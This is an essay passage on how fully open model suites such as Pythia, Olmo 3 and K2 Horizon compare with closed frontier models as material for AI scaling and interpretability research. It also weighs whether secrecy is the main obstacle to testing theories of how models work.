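Fully open model suites are the best substitute for access to frontier models. In 2023, the non-profit EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in 2025 with its data, code and checkpoints, including those from post-training. The table compares the largest model in each suite with the largest Llama 3 model. Meta disclosed that model's size and compute but did not release its training text.

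| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Training text released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 × 10²² | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |

Olmo 3 used about 1/36 as much training compute as a Llama model from the year before, and Pythia used less than 1/1000 as much. Current frontier models have probably used even more than that Llama model, but their developers don't publish the figures needed to calculate how much more.

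A newer suite narrows the gap in size. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) describes six models from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, released with their weights, code, training data and methodology. They largely share one architecture and training method, which should make them useful for studying scale. But the largest uses only 23 billion of its parameters on each token, so it differs from the small models in more than size. The announcement doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, and its performance claims come from the developers.

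These suites let researchers follow a circuit through training and look up the text the model had just been trained on. But they can't show the effect of a choice that every model in the suite shares. All the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so comparing them doesn't show how training on different text would have changed them. Open data can also become unavailable. Books3, a collection of pirated books inside the Pile, went offline at its main host in 2023 after a copyright complaint.

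Small models trained on artificial data give researchers complete control, since they write the rules that generate the data and can do hundreds of training runs. The results don't always carry over to real text. Allen-Zhu's did, but in Muşat and colleagues' work the effect of sequence length was the reverse of what it is in real text. Observational studies, such as the comparison of 92 open models, cover larger models at low cost, but they can't isolate causes and they depend on developers continuing to document their models.

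Outsiders can usually only send prompts to closed models and read the answers. This is enough to measure capabilities, as METR and ARC Prize do, but not to explain them. Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index say they give researchers free credits for prompting, and only Amazon and IBM disclose details of any deeper access. The lack of access makes claims about mechanisms hard to check. For example, Nanda and his colleagues checked Anthropic's findings about Claude on an open Qwen model, which made their failed replications hard to interpret.

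Park proposes public institutions with their own access to frontier models, data and experiments. A more modest arrangement could also work. Theorists would publish a formula for predicting a model's loss. Before a training run, a company would put its secret figures into the formula and give the prediction to an auditor, who would later publish it alongside the measured loss. This would show the public whether the formula extrapolates, without revealing the model's size, as long as the auditor also published the failures.

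### Is secrecy the main obstacle?

Researchers know only somewhat more about fully open models than about closed ones, which suggests that secrecy isn't the main obstacle. Pythia's weights, checkpoints and training text have been available for more than three years, but nobody has derived its scaling exponents from that text, and nobody can list its circuits. Even for the modular addition networks, where nothing is hidden, researchers still can't predict from the design factors alone which method a network will learn.

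Holtzman and colleagues expect the difficulty to remain even when companies release their models, because we lack a vocabulary for describing what models do. Sarkar points to another problem, the amount of training data. He calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read GPT-3's training text. At the same rate, Olmo 3's would take them over forty. Computers reduce this problem because they can count word pairs without anyone reading the text. Karkada and colleagues used such counts to explain why models arrange the months in a circle, but for most abilities nobody knows what to count.

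If the leading developers disclosed everything about their models, researchers could find out whether fitted constants hold at a thousand times the compute, how many test questions a model had already seen, and how much of its ability came from post-training. They would still lack a list of the skills in a text, an agreed definition of a feature, and the money to retrain a frontier model with one thing changed.

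Secrecy is the main obstacle to testing a theory on frontier models, but a theory that can't yet explain small open models like Pythia has problems that disclosing more about frontier models wouldn't fix. This argument is weaker for anything that appears only in very large or heavily post-trained models. If some abilities depend on mechanisms that small open models never develop, theorists can't start studying those mechanisms until someone releases an open model that has them.
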